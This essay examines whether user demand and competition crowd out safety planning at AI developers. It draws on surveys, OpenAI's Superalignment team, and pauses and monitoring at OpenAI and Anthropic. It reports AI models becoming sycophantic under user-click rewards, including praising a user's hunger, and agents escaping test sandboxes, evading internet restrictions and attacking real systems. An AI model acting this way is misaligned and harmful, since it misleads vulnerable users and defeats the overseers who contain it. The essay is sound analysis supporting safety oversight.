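Hardly any of these surveys ask about AI that companies do not yet use. The best exception is *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), for which Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025. Of their companies, 23 percent used AI agents at least moderately, and 74 percent expected to within two years. Only 21 percent had a mature model for governing autonomous agents.

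Deloitte bases its conclusion that AI agents are spreading faster than guardrails on a comparison of future use with present governance. Today's figures for use and governance are nearly equal, though they may not describe the same companies.

A company that works out how to govern agents before using them is planning ahead for safety. Deloitte's figures imply that at least 51 percent of companies expect to move from little or no use of agents to at least moderate use. Even if every company with mature governance were in that group, 30 percent of all companies would expect to make this move but not yet have mature governance. They have up to two years to prepare, so some may not have started. Deloitte could calculate the actual share from its existing survey responses.

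A Grant Thornton survey asked whether organizations had tested a plan for responding to AI failures, which is harder to exaggerate than having "mature" governance. Insurance Business' *Widening 'AI proof gap' exposes weak governance behind board-level enthusiasm* reports that nearly three in four organizations were piloting or running autonomous AI, but only one in five had tested such a plan.

Early planning can also go wrong. The head of AI strategy at a large European bank told Deloitte that many organizations had built infrastructure and governance for traditional AI models before language models arrived, so they had prepared "for a different future". Their experience is a good reason to avoid detailed plans for one kind of AI, but a weaker reason to avoid general preparations, such as deciding who can shut a system down.

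### Why the surveys can't settle the question

The main result of each company survey suits its sponsor or publisher:

| Survey | What the sponsor or publisher sells | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Flow | AI governance | Pressure for speed holds governance back |
| Trend Micro | AI security | Managers feel pressed to approve risky AI |
| Steffen | Data protection | Security reviews delay projects |
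| Zapier | Automation software | Manual governance slows projects |
| Deloitte | Consulting | Agents are spreading faster than governance |

The answers may still be honest, but the sponsors chose the questions. Protegrity's survey asked how valuable respondents would find "AI-ready data without roadblocks", wording that favors a positive answer, and 91.5 percent said very or extremely valuable.

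Answers also differ by role. In Zapier's survey, 44 percent of leaders said teams wait for approval when governance causes a delay, but only 19 percent of practitioners said they pause work. Zapier and Deloitte both excluded companies that don't regularly use AI. This leaves out companies where reviewers stopped AI entirely, so the surveys probably make review look weaker than it is.

The surveys' most serious problem for the question of displacement is that they mix sources of pressure. "Internal demand" in Trend Micro's survey could come from an overworked analyst or a chief executive, and "speed to market" sounds more like competition than demand from either. Academic researchers also mix these sources. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), interviewers asked product managers about "business pressures, such as speed to market".

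Studies can distinguish between sources of pressure to adopt AI. *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025) recorded stress from a competitor's public success separately from pressure by several stakeholders. One interviewee said that companies felt pushed toward AI and were not looking for good uses themselves. If that is common, much of what managers call pressure to adopt AI is not urgent demand from the people doing the work.

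### A question that would measure displacement

A useful survey would start with work that a company had already scheduled, and would ask:

1. A year ago, how many staff hours had you set aside for the risks of AI capabilities that you did not yet have or use?
2. How many of those hours did staff spend on that work?
3. Where did the missing hours go: to requests from staff or customers who wanted a tool immediately, an executive's order, a response to a competitor, budget cuts, or something else?
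4. If there had been half as many requests from users, how much more of the planned work would you have done?

Suppose a company planned 1,000 hours of work on the safety of future AI but spent only 600. It lost 250 hours to tools staff had requested, 100 to an executive's project and 50 to a resignation. Urgent demand displaced at most 250 hours, a quarter of the plan. If the manager thinks half of those hours would have gone to other work anyway, the estimate falls to 125. A company that planned no hours would report no displacement, so researchers should count such companies separately and ask them why they had no plan.

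Managers may misremember events or blame the people who annoyed them most, so researchers should check their answers against timesheets and survey the same companies again every few months. Deng and colleagues describe a researcher who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, so long-term studies are feasible.

Researchers could also add an experiment to an ordinary survey. Managers would be randomly assigned to read about urgent requests from staff, an order from the chief executive, a rival's launch, or none of these. Each would then divide ten staff-weeks between current work and planning for future AI. If answers had a standard deviation of about two weeks, detecting a half-week difference between two groups would take roughly 250 managers in each, or 1,000 in all, less than a third of Deloitte's sample. The choices would be hypothetical, but the experiment would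 separate the effect of user demand from the effects of orders and competition, which the existing surveys do not.

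## Case reports from AI developers

AI developers feel pressure from users faster than the Pentagon or a hospital does, because many of their customers can switch to a rival's model the same day. Developers also employ many of the people who study what future models might do. Outsiders learn how developers balance user demand with this research from company statements, a stock market filing, leaks and people who resigned.

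User demand can affect a developer's safety work in four ways. Serving customers requires the same chips as safety experiments. A promised launch date limits how long testers have to test a model. Managers can move researchers from safety work to a product that needs help. Developers also use customers' ratings to train their models, so what users like this month affects how the next version behaves.

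A rival's progress can cause much of this too, often because the company fears losing the same users. The order of events helps distinguish the two causes. Demand is the more likely cause if a company acts after its own users complain or overload its servers, while competition is more likely if it acts when a rival launches something, before any users have left.

### Who gets the computing power

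In March 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released an image generator. So many people used it to make pictures that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, joked that its chips were melting. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said that the company had moved computing power from research to serving users, and that this had set back its future work somewhat. He was talking about research in general, and OpenAI hasn't said whether any safety work lost computing power.

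Over longer periods, customers don't seem to have taken a growing share of computing power from research. The best recent figures come from the filing that Anthropic made in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Its computing cost $8.9 billion in the first half of the year, and an estimated third or less of that went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has estimates for 2025 that also cover two Chinese developers:

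| Developer and period | Research and development | Serving customers | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | Less than a third | Under 33% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures "somewhat speculative" because they rest on press reports. The 2026 filing may also separate research from service differently, so the fall from 40 percent may not be real. But Anthropic's sales were growing very quickly, and customers' share should have risen if they had been displacing research.

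A rich company can respond to a computing shortage by spending more. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The investor research site Sacra adds that the company's adjusted operating margin fell from 19 to 15 percent that quarter, which Anthropic blamed mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. The shortage cost Anthropic's owners money but may not have reduced the computing available to its researchers. Not every developer can spend this much. Sevilla estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that worldwide demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

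Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its computing for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If that week was typical, and a third of all computing served customers while the rest went to research, safety work would have used 4 percent of the total, other research 63 percent and customers 33 percent. If customer demand then halved and research absorbed the spare chips in the same proportions, safety's share would rise to 5 percent. If managers instead doubled safety's portion of research, its share would rise to 8 percent without reducing the computing available to customers.

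These rough numbers suggest that a safety team competes for chips mostly with researchers building the next model, and less with customers. A fall in customer demand may free even fewer chips than the numbers imply, because some of the chips that serve a developer's customers belong to Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may be unable to move those chips to research.

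The six percent figure doesn't prove neglect, because some safety work, such as deciding who may stop a model, needs hardly any computing. The figure also doesn't separate tests of current models from planning for later ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that all leading developers publish how they divide their computing, partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Weekly figures would be far more useful than a figure for a single week. If safety's share fell whenever customer traffic jumped and recovered when traffic fell, that would be direct evidence that customer demand displaces safety work.

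Customers may matter more in the future. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Sacra's figures imply third-quarter sales of about $17 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal nearly 12 years of revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. A company with commitments that large has a strong reason to fund whatever keeps customers, as the disk drive makers in Christensen and Bower's study did.

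### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to work out within four years how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and OpenAI promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured. The case is unusually valuable as evidence because OpenAI had said publicly how much planning it intended, while in most organizations one has to guess how much would have happened without urgent demand.

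Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received close to that amount and instead drew on OpenAI's regular computing budget. According to Quartz's summary of the Fortune story, Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips than that budget allowed. OpenAI had apparently never settled what it had promised. One person said the 20 percent could have meant 20 percent in each of four years or 5 percent a year.

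The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI's spending on computing grows about threefold a year, by You's estimate. If its computing power grew at the same rate, a fifth of the 2023 stock would have been less than 7 percent of the total a year later and about 2 percent after two years. Keeping the promise would have been hardest in the first year, when managers refused the requests.

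Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Goldman (2024) reported that OpenAI was dissolving the team and folding its work into other research. Leike publicly explained his resignation, saying that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

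Leike's complaint about products suggests that user demand played a part. But neither he nor OpenAI has said what the chips his team was refused were used for. OpenAI may have used them to serve ChatGPT's customers, or to train a model to stay ahead of Google's. Office politics may have mattered as much. Sutskever, the team's most senior advocate, voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and was largely absent from the company after Altman returned. Without his support, the team might have been refused the chips even if OpenAI had had half as many customers.

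I think Superalignment is the best documented case of a developer planning work on future AI and then not doing much of it, though the cause is unresolved.

The original pledge was to prepare for future systems, but in August 2024 Altman described the 20 percent as a commitment to safety efforts across the entire company. That is much easier to keep, because OpenAI could meet it by testing models it is about to sell.

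### The teams that followed

By that August, many of the people who would have done the work had left. Fortune (2024) named eight of them, including cofounder John Schulman, who had taken over alignment research after Leike. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told the magazine that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left.

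OpenAI also had a group called AGI Readiness, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. The group broke up in October 2024 when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage thought neither OpenAI nor the world was ready, but he said he was leaving mainly to publish more freely and be independent of the industry, so customer demand had little to do with the breakup.

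Another group, Mission Alignment, was meant to keep staff and the public focused on OpenAI's stated mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. OpenAI created it in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026, moving its six or seven members to other teams. OpenAI called this a routine reorganization and made the group's leader, Joshua Achiam, the company's "chief futurist".

The remaining team, Preparedness, looks for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. In July 2024 OpenAI moved the team's first head, Aleksander Madry, to a research project on AI reasoning. The project was not a product that users were waiting for, so the move is not clear evidence that user demand displaced safety work. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of Preparedness, and two months later it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic.

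Unlike the groups that OpenAI broke up, Preparedness tests models before release, so a launch depends on its results. March and Simon's theory would predict that it lasts longer, since it has deadlines and a clear product. With so few teams, this could be a coincidence. OpenAI also continued its safety work after breaking up those groups. It has kept doing alignment research under other names, and in 2026 it paused training of its strongest models over safety concerns.

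### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of a failure caused by user ratings. The failure could have happened even if nobody had been in a hurry. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users by flattering them or by endorsing their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

After a language model's basic training, OpenAI has it answer many prompts and scores the answers. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. For an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, OpenAI added a signal based on users' clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memories of past conversations. Each change had looked good individually, but OpenAI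 believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' clicks give them 0.4 and 0.8. If clicks have a weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

- 0.7 − 0.3*w* for the candid answer
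- 0.5 + 0.3*w* for the flattering answer

The candid answer wins as long as *w* is below one-third. With a weight of 0.2 on clicks, it scores 0.64 and the flattering answer scores 0.56. If a second change favors flattery just as much and also has a weight of 0.2, the combined weight is 0.4, and the flattering answer wins by 0.62 to 0.58. A tester who tried either change alone would have missed this problem because the candid answer would still have won.

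OpenAI's automated tests before launch generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand thought the new version's behavior was slightly off, though they worried more about its tone than about sycophancy. No launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work had not become part of the launch process.

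OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than testers' unease and released the update to GPT-4o. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Complaints followed quickly. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT responded by praising the hunger. On Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

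The company then promised to treat bad behavior, including sycophancy and deception, as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence of the behavior is testers' judgment. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, said it would give hands-on testing more weight, and planned a trial phase for users who want to give feedback early.

All of this can be explained without competition. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a rival, and the update was one of a regular series. The pressure came from users, but they weren't demanding anything urgently. They clicked on answers they liked, and OpenAI used those clicks both in training and in deciding to launch.

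The work that lost out was mostly a check on a current system. The research on emotional reliance was closer to planning. It had not strictly been displaced, because people were doing it, but it had no influence over the launch. A required test based on that research might have helped, but more staff hours for it would not have.

### How users brought GPT-4o back

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users were upset, some because they had built their work around the older model, and others because they had come to treat it as a friend and felt, from what they wrote, that they had lost one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, agreed within about a day to let paying subscribers have it back. OpenAI kept it available until February 13, 2026, by which time only about 0.1 percent of users chose it on a given day.

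This is a much clearer case of urgent user demand than the April update, because no rival had launched anything that would explain the reversal and the people complaining were existing customers who could cancel their subscriptions.

It's less clear that safety suffered. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o largely to simplify a confusing menu of models, so restoring it didn't reverse a safety decision, or at least not one the company has made public. But in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less than half as often as GPT-4o. Some of the people who most wanted GPT-4o back may have been among those most affected by its tendency to agree with them.

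Those who say institutions neglect present users have a point here too. It is poor treatment to withdraw overnight a tool that people rely on, and OpenAI could easily have given a few weeks' notice. Planning for notice would also have been sensible, because a developer may one day have to withdraw a model that is dangerous, and OpenAI learned in August that even a small minority of attached users can make withdrawal difficult.

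### Shorter tests and the "code red"

Launch dates have also put pressure on testers. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week before the model's May launch, and had invited staff to the launch party before the tests were finished. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the teams.

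The following April, people who had tested OpenAI's models told the Financial Times that they sometimes got only days to test a model. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, got up to six months. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, responded that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient.

Automation partly justifies shorter testing, since a computer can repeat in an hour what took a person a week. But one former tester told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. An automated test can find such a capability quickly if somebody already knew to look for it. So shorter testing is safer the more planning a developer has done, and riskier if the same rush has reduced the planning.

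The pressure described in both reports seems to have come mostly from competitors. The Financial Times' sources blamed the race among developers. Customers could hardly have been demanding GPT-4o, because they didn't know about it until OpenAI announced it, one day before Google's annual developer conference. Seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 also allege that OpenAI rushed the model's release to beat Google, though the plaintiffs have an interest in describing events that way.

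Competition from Google also prompted the "code red" at OpenAI. On December 1, 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman told staff in a memo that improving ChatGPT was an emergency. According to press accounts, he postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse, and he encouraged staff to transfer temporarily to the ChatGPT effort. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, said that the code red had helped but was not the reason the model came out that week.

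Altman said afterward that Gemini 3 had affected ChatGPT's figures less than the company had feared. So he declared the emergency before many users had left, which suggests that competition prompted it. All the postponed projects that reporters identified were commercial products. The memo is good evidence that a developer can redirect staff within days, but there is no public evidence that the staff came from safety planning.

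The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman's code red memo called for "better use of user signals", which include one-click feedback of the kind that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic in the April update. A rival's launch thus gave users' ratings more influence over training. OpenAI had added tests for sycophancy since April, so the result may differ. But those tests cover a failure the company has already had, and users may also reward failures that nobody has identified yet.

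### Low risk from limited models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives an idea of what planning for stronger models would have to achieve. It argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the argument.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the section's conclusion as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

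The review was fairly lightweight. METR worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Anthropic presumably wanted more than praise, since it chose METR as the reviewer.

Limited capability is a sound reason for confidence, but it may not last long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled human would need. On METR's mostly software tasks, that length doubles about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold in a year. The best public models have reached 27 hours on some tasks. METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and again agreed that catastrophic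 risk from the July models was low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

One limitation Anthropic lists for its analysis is that capabilities may change suddenly with scale. Better monitoring and better methods for detecting hidden misalignment would therefore have to be ready before models are capable enough to require them. Developing these tools is planning for the safety of future AI, even though those models may be only months away.

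METR didn't investigate why the methods aren't ready, and the methods may be hard to invent. If time pressure is part of the reason, Anthropic's statements suggest that it comes more from competitors than from customers. Days before the company proposed its measurements, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. In Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic confirms that it won't slow down alone and claims that it will lose to rivals unless AI takes over more of the work of improving AI.

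### The case for releasing early

Developers have a serious reply to the charge that user demand displaces planning. OpenAI has long defended *iterative deployment*, the practice of releasing a series of gradually stronger models and learning from how people use each one. On this view, real use reveals problems that planners would miss, and revenue from users pays for safety research. If that is right, denying users access in order to plan for the models of 2029 would lead to worse plans and less money to carry them out.

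The April update partly supports this. OpenAI wrote that it had realized how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. A planning group in 2023 could easily have spent all its time on more dramatic dangers. The company's tests missed the sycophancy, but public use exposed it within days, and OpenAI was able to undo the update in about 24 hours.

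But real use had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test liked it, and users are much better at reporting failures that annoy them than failures they enjoy. The testers who felt uneasy were judging the model by what it ought to do, so their judgment was a better guide to that kind of failure than the users' clicks.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o took longer to surface. OpenAI learned how strong it was only in August 2025, more than a year after release, when it tried to withdraw the model. Planners might never have discovered this, but OpenAI found out only after people had grown dependent on the model, as Collingridge's dilemma would predict. Learning by release works best when the developer can still reverse a release, and people's use of a model can make that harder.

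The argument that customer revenue helps fund safety work is stronger than critics usually admit. If research took two-thirds of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, and safety work took 6 percent of research computing throughout, safety work used about $360 million of computing. That is nearly as much as the company spent on all computing and infrastructure in 2023. Customers made much of this spending possible. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion.

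Revenue doesn't automatically reach safety teams. OpenAI's sales grew quickly in 2023 and 2024 while it was refusing Superalignment's requests for chips. If the danger depends on how capable the models are, and the other 94 percent of research computing is making them more capable, a safety budget can also grow every year and still fall behind what is needed. I don't think anyone knows how much safety research a given advance in capability requires, so neither the $360 million nor the 6 percent shows whether Anthropic is doing enough.

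Iterative deployment is weakest for the risks that METR examined. If today's models are safe mainly because they can't do much harm, a year of uneventful use is little evidence that a model capable of serious harm would be safe. Some of the danger would also arise inside the developer, for example if AI agents did most of the research on their successors and nobody could properly check it. Customers wouldn't see those successors until later, so the developer couldn't rely on their complaints as a warning.

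## Which organizational structures protect forward-looking work

Customers can't complain about a model they have never used, so an institution that wants early warning of its dangers has to pay somebody to look for them and keep urgent work from taking that person's time, resources or authority. Organizations have tried several ways of protecting work like this, mostly in product development, spaceflight and checks on current AI. Their experience is better evidence of how each protection works and fails than of how much planning for future AI it would preserve.

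### Reserved resources

Reserving staff, money and computing power for forward-looking work stops urgent work from taking them. OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power to its Superalignment team failed partly because the company never settled what the 20 percent meant, so nobody could prove a breach. An enforceable promise needs a measurable amount, a rule on which work qualifies, regularly published figures, and somebody with power over the budget who can object to a shortfall.

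Suppose a developer promises its planning team 5 percent of each quarter's research computing for safety work on future models. Research uses 100 million chip-hours in the spring, but the team gets only 3 million of the 5 million it was promised. Under an enforceable rule, the developer would publish the gap within a month and owe the team an extra 2 million hours in the summer. A board committee could delay the next large training run until the team received them. Setting the reserve as a percentage lets it grow with the company. But the late hours only help if the team gets them before the model it is planning for is built.

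OpenAI has something close to a working reserve for monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its strongest models for dangerous behavior takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as those models use to produce output. The amount grows with the models' output, and managers don't have to approve it again each quarter. OpenAI won't bill customers for it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This monitoring checks present systems, but a developer could fund planning in a similar way, for example by setting aside 1 percent of every large training run to prepare for the next one.

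It is harder to reserve staff for forward-looking work than to reserve chips. Oliverio reported that most posts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI division were empty, and an empty post may save money for whoever controls the budget. Letting the division spend the unused salaries on outside help would remove that saving.

Companies can also move staff to safety work quickly. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three incidents in which its models had escaped a test environment and reached real systems. It then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams, according to the Beijing business daily 北京商报 in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Anthropic gave up a lot of product work without any rule requiring it to, but only after something had gone wrong, and planning for future models can't wait for an incident.

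### Separate units

A separate unit mainly protects its staff's time and attention, because they don't also have to handle urgent requests. O'Reilly and Tushman's *The Ambidextrous Organization* compares this structure with others in 35 attempts to launch breakthrough products or services, made by 15 business units in nine industries.

| Structure | Attempts | Share that reached their goals |
|---|---|---|
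| Inside the existing departments | 7 | 25% |
| Cross-functional team outside the normal hierarchy | 9 | None |
| Independent team without support from senior managers | 4 | None |
| Separate unit linked to the senior team | 15 | Over 90% |

O'Reilly and Tushman call the most successful structure "ambidextrous". In this structure, a new unit has its own staff, methods and culture, but the senior managers who run the existing business also oversee the unit and can share money and expertise with it. The existing business nearly always held steady or improved under this structure, and often declined under the others. Of the eight projects that switched to it, seven did much better afterward. Of the three that switched away from it, two did much worse.

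A success rate over 90 percent means that at least 14 of the 15 projects with their own unit and senior backing succeeded. The other 20 attempts produced at most two successes, though the exact count is unclear because the reported 25 percent of seven isn't a whole number. That gap is too wide to be luck, but it may not all be due to structure. Companies chose their own structures, and a chief executive who gives a project its own unit and senior backing probably believes in it more and spends more on it. Success could mean sales or just the "application of practical market or technical learning", which leaves room for generous scoring. Companies also tend to reorganize projects that are doing badly, some of which would have recovered anyway. Where a new product was meant to replace an existing one, projects inside the existing departments did equally well.

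One of the cases shows what can happen when a unit is too separate. In 1995 USA Today set up its online news service on a different floor from the newspaper, with staff from outside. The paper's other executives saw it as a competitor and shared little with it, so it ran short of cash and began losing talented people. The publisher kept the unit separate but replaced its head. He also gave executives a common bonus and told the leaders of the newspaper, the website and a new television unit to work closely together, and they began holding daily editorial meetings. The publisher also dismissed 40 percent of his executive team, which few public institutions could do.

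The contact lens maker Ciba Vision combined separate units with a reserved budget. In 1991 its president canceled dozens of small projects on conventional lenses and dedicated the whole corporate research budget to breakthroughs. Annual sales grew from about $300 million to over $1 billion in ten years. Wearers of conventional lenses presumably missed some small improvements in the meantime.

A planning unit for future AI would have no customers to defend its budget, so it would depend on its senior sponsors for much longer than a successful new product does. The structure that worked for these companies combined senior sponsors with a dedicated staff. The Pentagon's Futures Steering Committee has powerful sponsors but no staff of its own.

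### The Office of Net Assessment

For half a century the Pentagon also had a unit, the Office of Net Assessment, with its own staff and a single powerful sponsor. Created in 1973, it compared US forces with those of likely enemies and looked 20 to 30 years ahead. It had about a dozen staff and cost $10 million to $20 million a year, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025). Even the higher figure is less than one dollar in every 40,000 the Pentagon spends.

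The office's influence often depended on who was secretary of defense. Donald Rumsfeld relied heavily on its founder, Andrew Marshall, in the early 2000s, but some of the office's studies had only one or two readers. Critics said that it ignored the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan in favor of distant threats, and Gates made a similar criticism of the defense establishment in general. The Independent reported that a desire to focus on more immediate threats had already influenced the choice of a new director in 2015.

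On March 13, 2025, Hegseth ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that he reassigned its staff, canceled its contracts and gave his deputy 30 days to plan a replacement. A spokesman said the decision would focus resources on "the most pressing national security challenges". Hegseth restored the office that October with a smaller budget, according to the encyclopedia entry *Office of Net Assessment*, which cites the Washington Post. But a Department of Defense (2026) list puts Net Assessment under former and disestablished positions. Both accounts could be true if the office survived without its senior post.

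A leader's decision explains the closure of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment better than urgent demand does. The closure looks like displacement in one respect, because planners moved to jobs that the Pentagon called "mission-critical". But nobody in the field is known to have asked for them, and the war with Iran was almost a year away. Yang (2025), in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*, writes that the closure turned the Pentagon toward short-term priorities but thinks the reasons were partly political. Senator Chuck Grassley had criticized the office's spending for years and had urged Hegseth in January to close it. He celebrated the end of a "wasteful and ineffective" office in a press release, *Grassley Praises President Trump's Move to Shutter DOD's Office of Net Assessment*.

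Defenders at the think tank CNAS (2025) credit the Pentagon office with anticipating China's military challenge decades ahead. If they are right, the office was very good value for money. A fair judgment would also count the threats it predicted that never came, because an office that runs thousands of war games will be right about something.

### Independent authority to stop work

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, killing all seven people on board. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged its left wing during launch. The accident investigation board found that schedule pressure had affected managers' judgment. NASA had set a deadline of February 19, 2004 to complete the core of the International Space Station, and managers had a screensaver that counted down to it.

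During Columbia's flight, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain any. The manager who chaired the meetings about the flight also had duties on the next launch, which could have been delayed if foam had counted as a serious danger. The board noted that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe.

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver. The authority would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Until then, the shuttle program had paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it.

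By early 2005, NASA had set up a version of this in which the chief engineer gave selected engineers authority over particular systems. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator that year, soon replaced it with a simpler chain through the engineering heads of NASA's centers. The arrangement was tested in June 2006, when the chief engineer and the head of safety recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because of remaining concerns about foam. Griffin overruled them, and they chose not to appeal because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely.

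So the technical authority could not in practice stop a launch, but it could make the administrator take responsibility for the decision openly. NASA lost no shuttle in the 22 flights after Columbia. This is weak evidence that the reform worked, because at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights was already about 67 percent.

One of the board's models, the US Navy's SUBSAFE program, has a longer record. The Navy created it after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. Under SUBSAFE, the managers responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule cannot waive its safety requirements themselves. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one at sea, which was not SUBSAFE certified. Submarines also improved in other ways, but the program very likely made some difference.

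Columbia's schedule pressure came from leaders rather than users, and both programs check existing machines. The programs are still relevant to planning because somebody will eventually have to enforce the plans, often near a deadline.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI has paused its own work more than once. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. In August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and it prioritized safety and alignment research when moving work to new, more secure systems.

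On September 20 an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to a company statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Work resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The wider pause was probably shorter, because Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates that decision to September 25.

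Existing users lost almost nothing. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running in September, as 北京商报 reported. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* predicted that the August changes would mean longer waits for new agents, a real inconvenience but a much smaller one than losing a tool already in use. The main effect was on research, where OpenAI acknowledged delays and great expense. Neither pause shows what the company would do if it had to withdraw a product people relied on.

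The pauses also aren't evidence that anyone independent could have ordered them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Leaders can therefore order a pause, but an adviser who wants one against their wishes can only appeal to the board.

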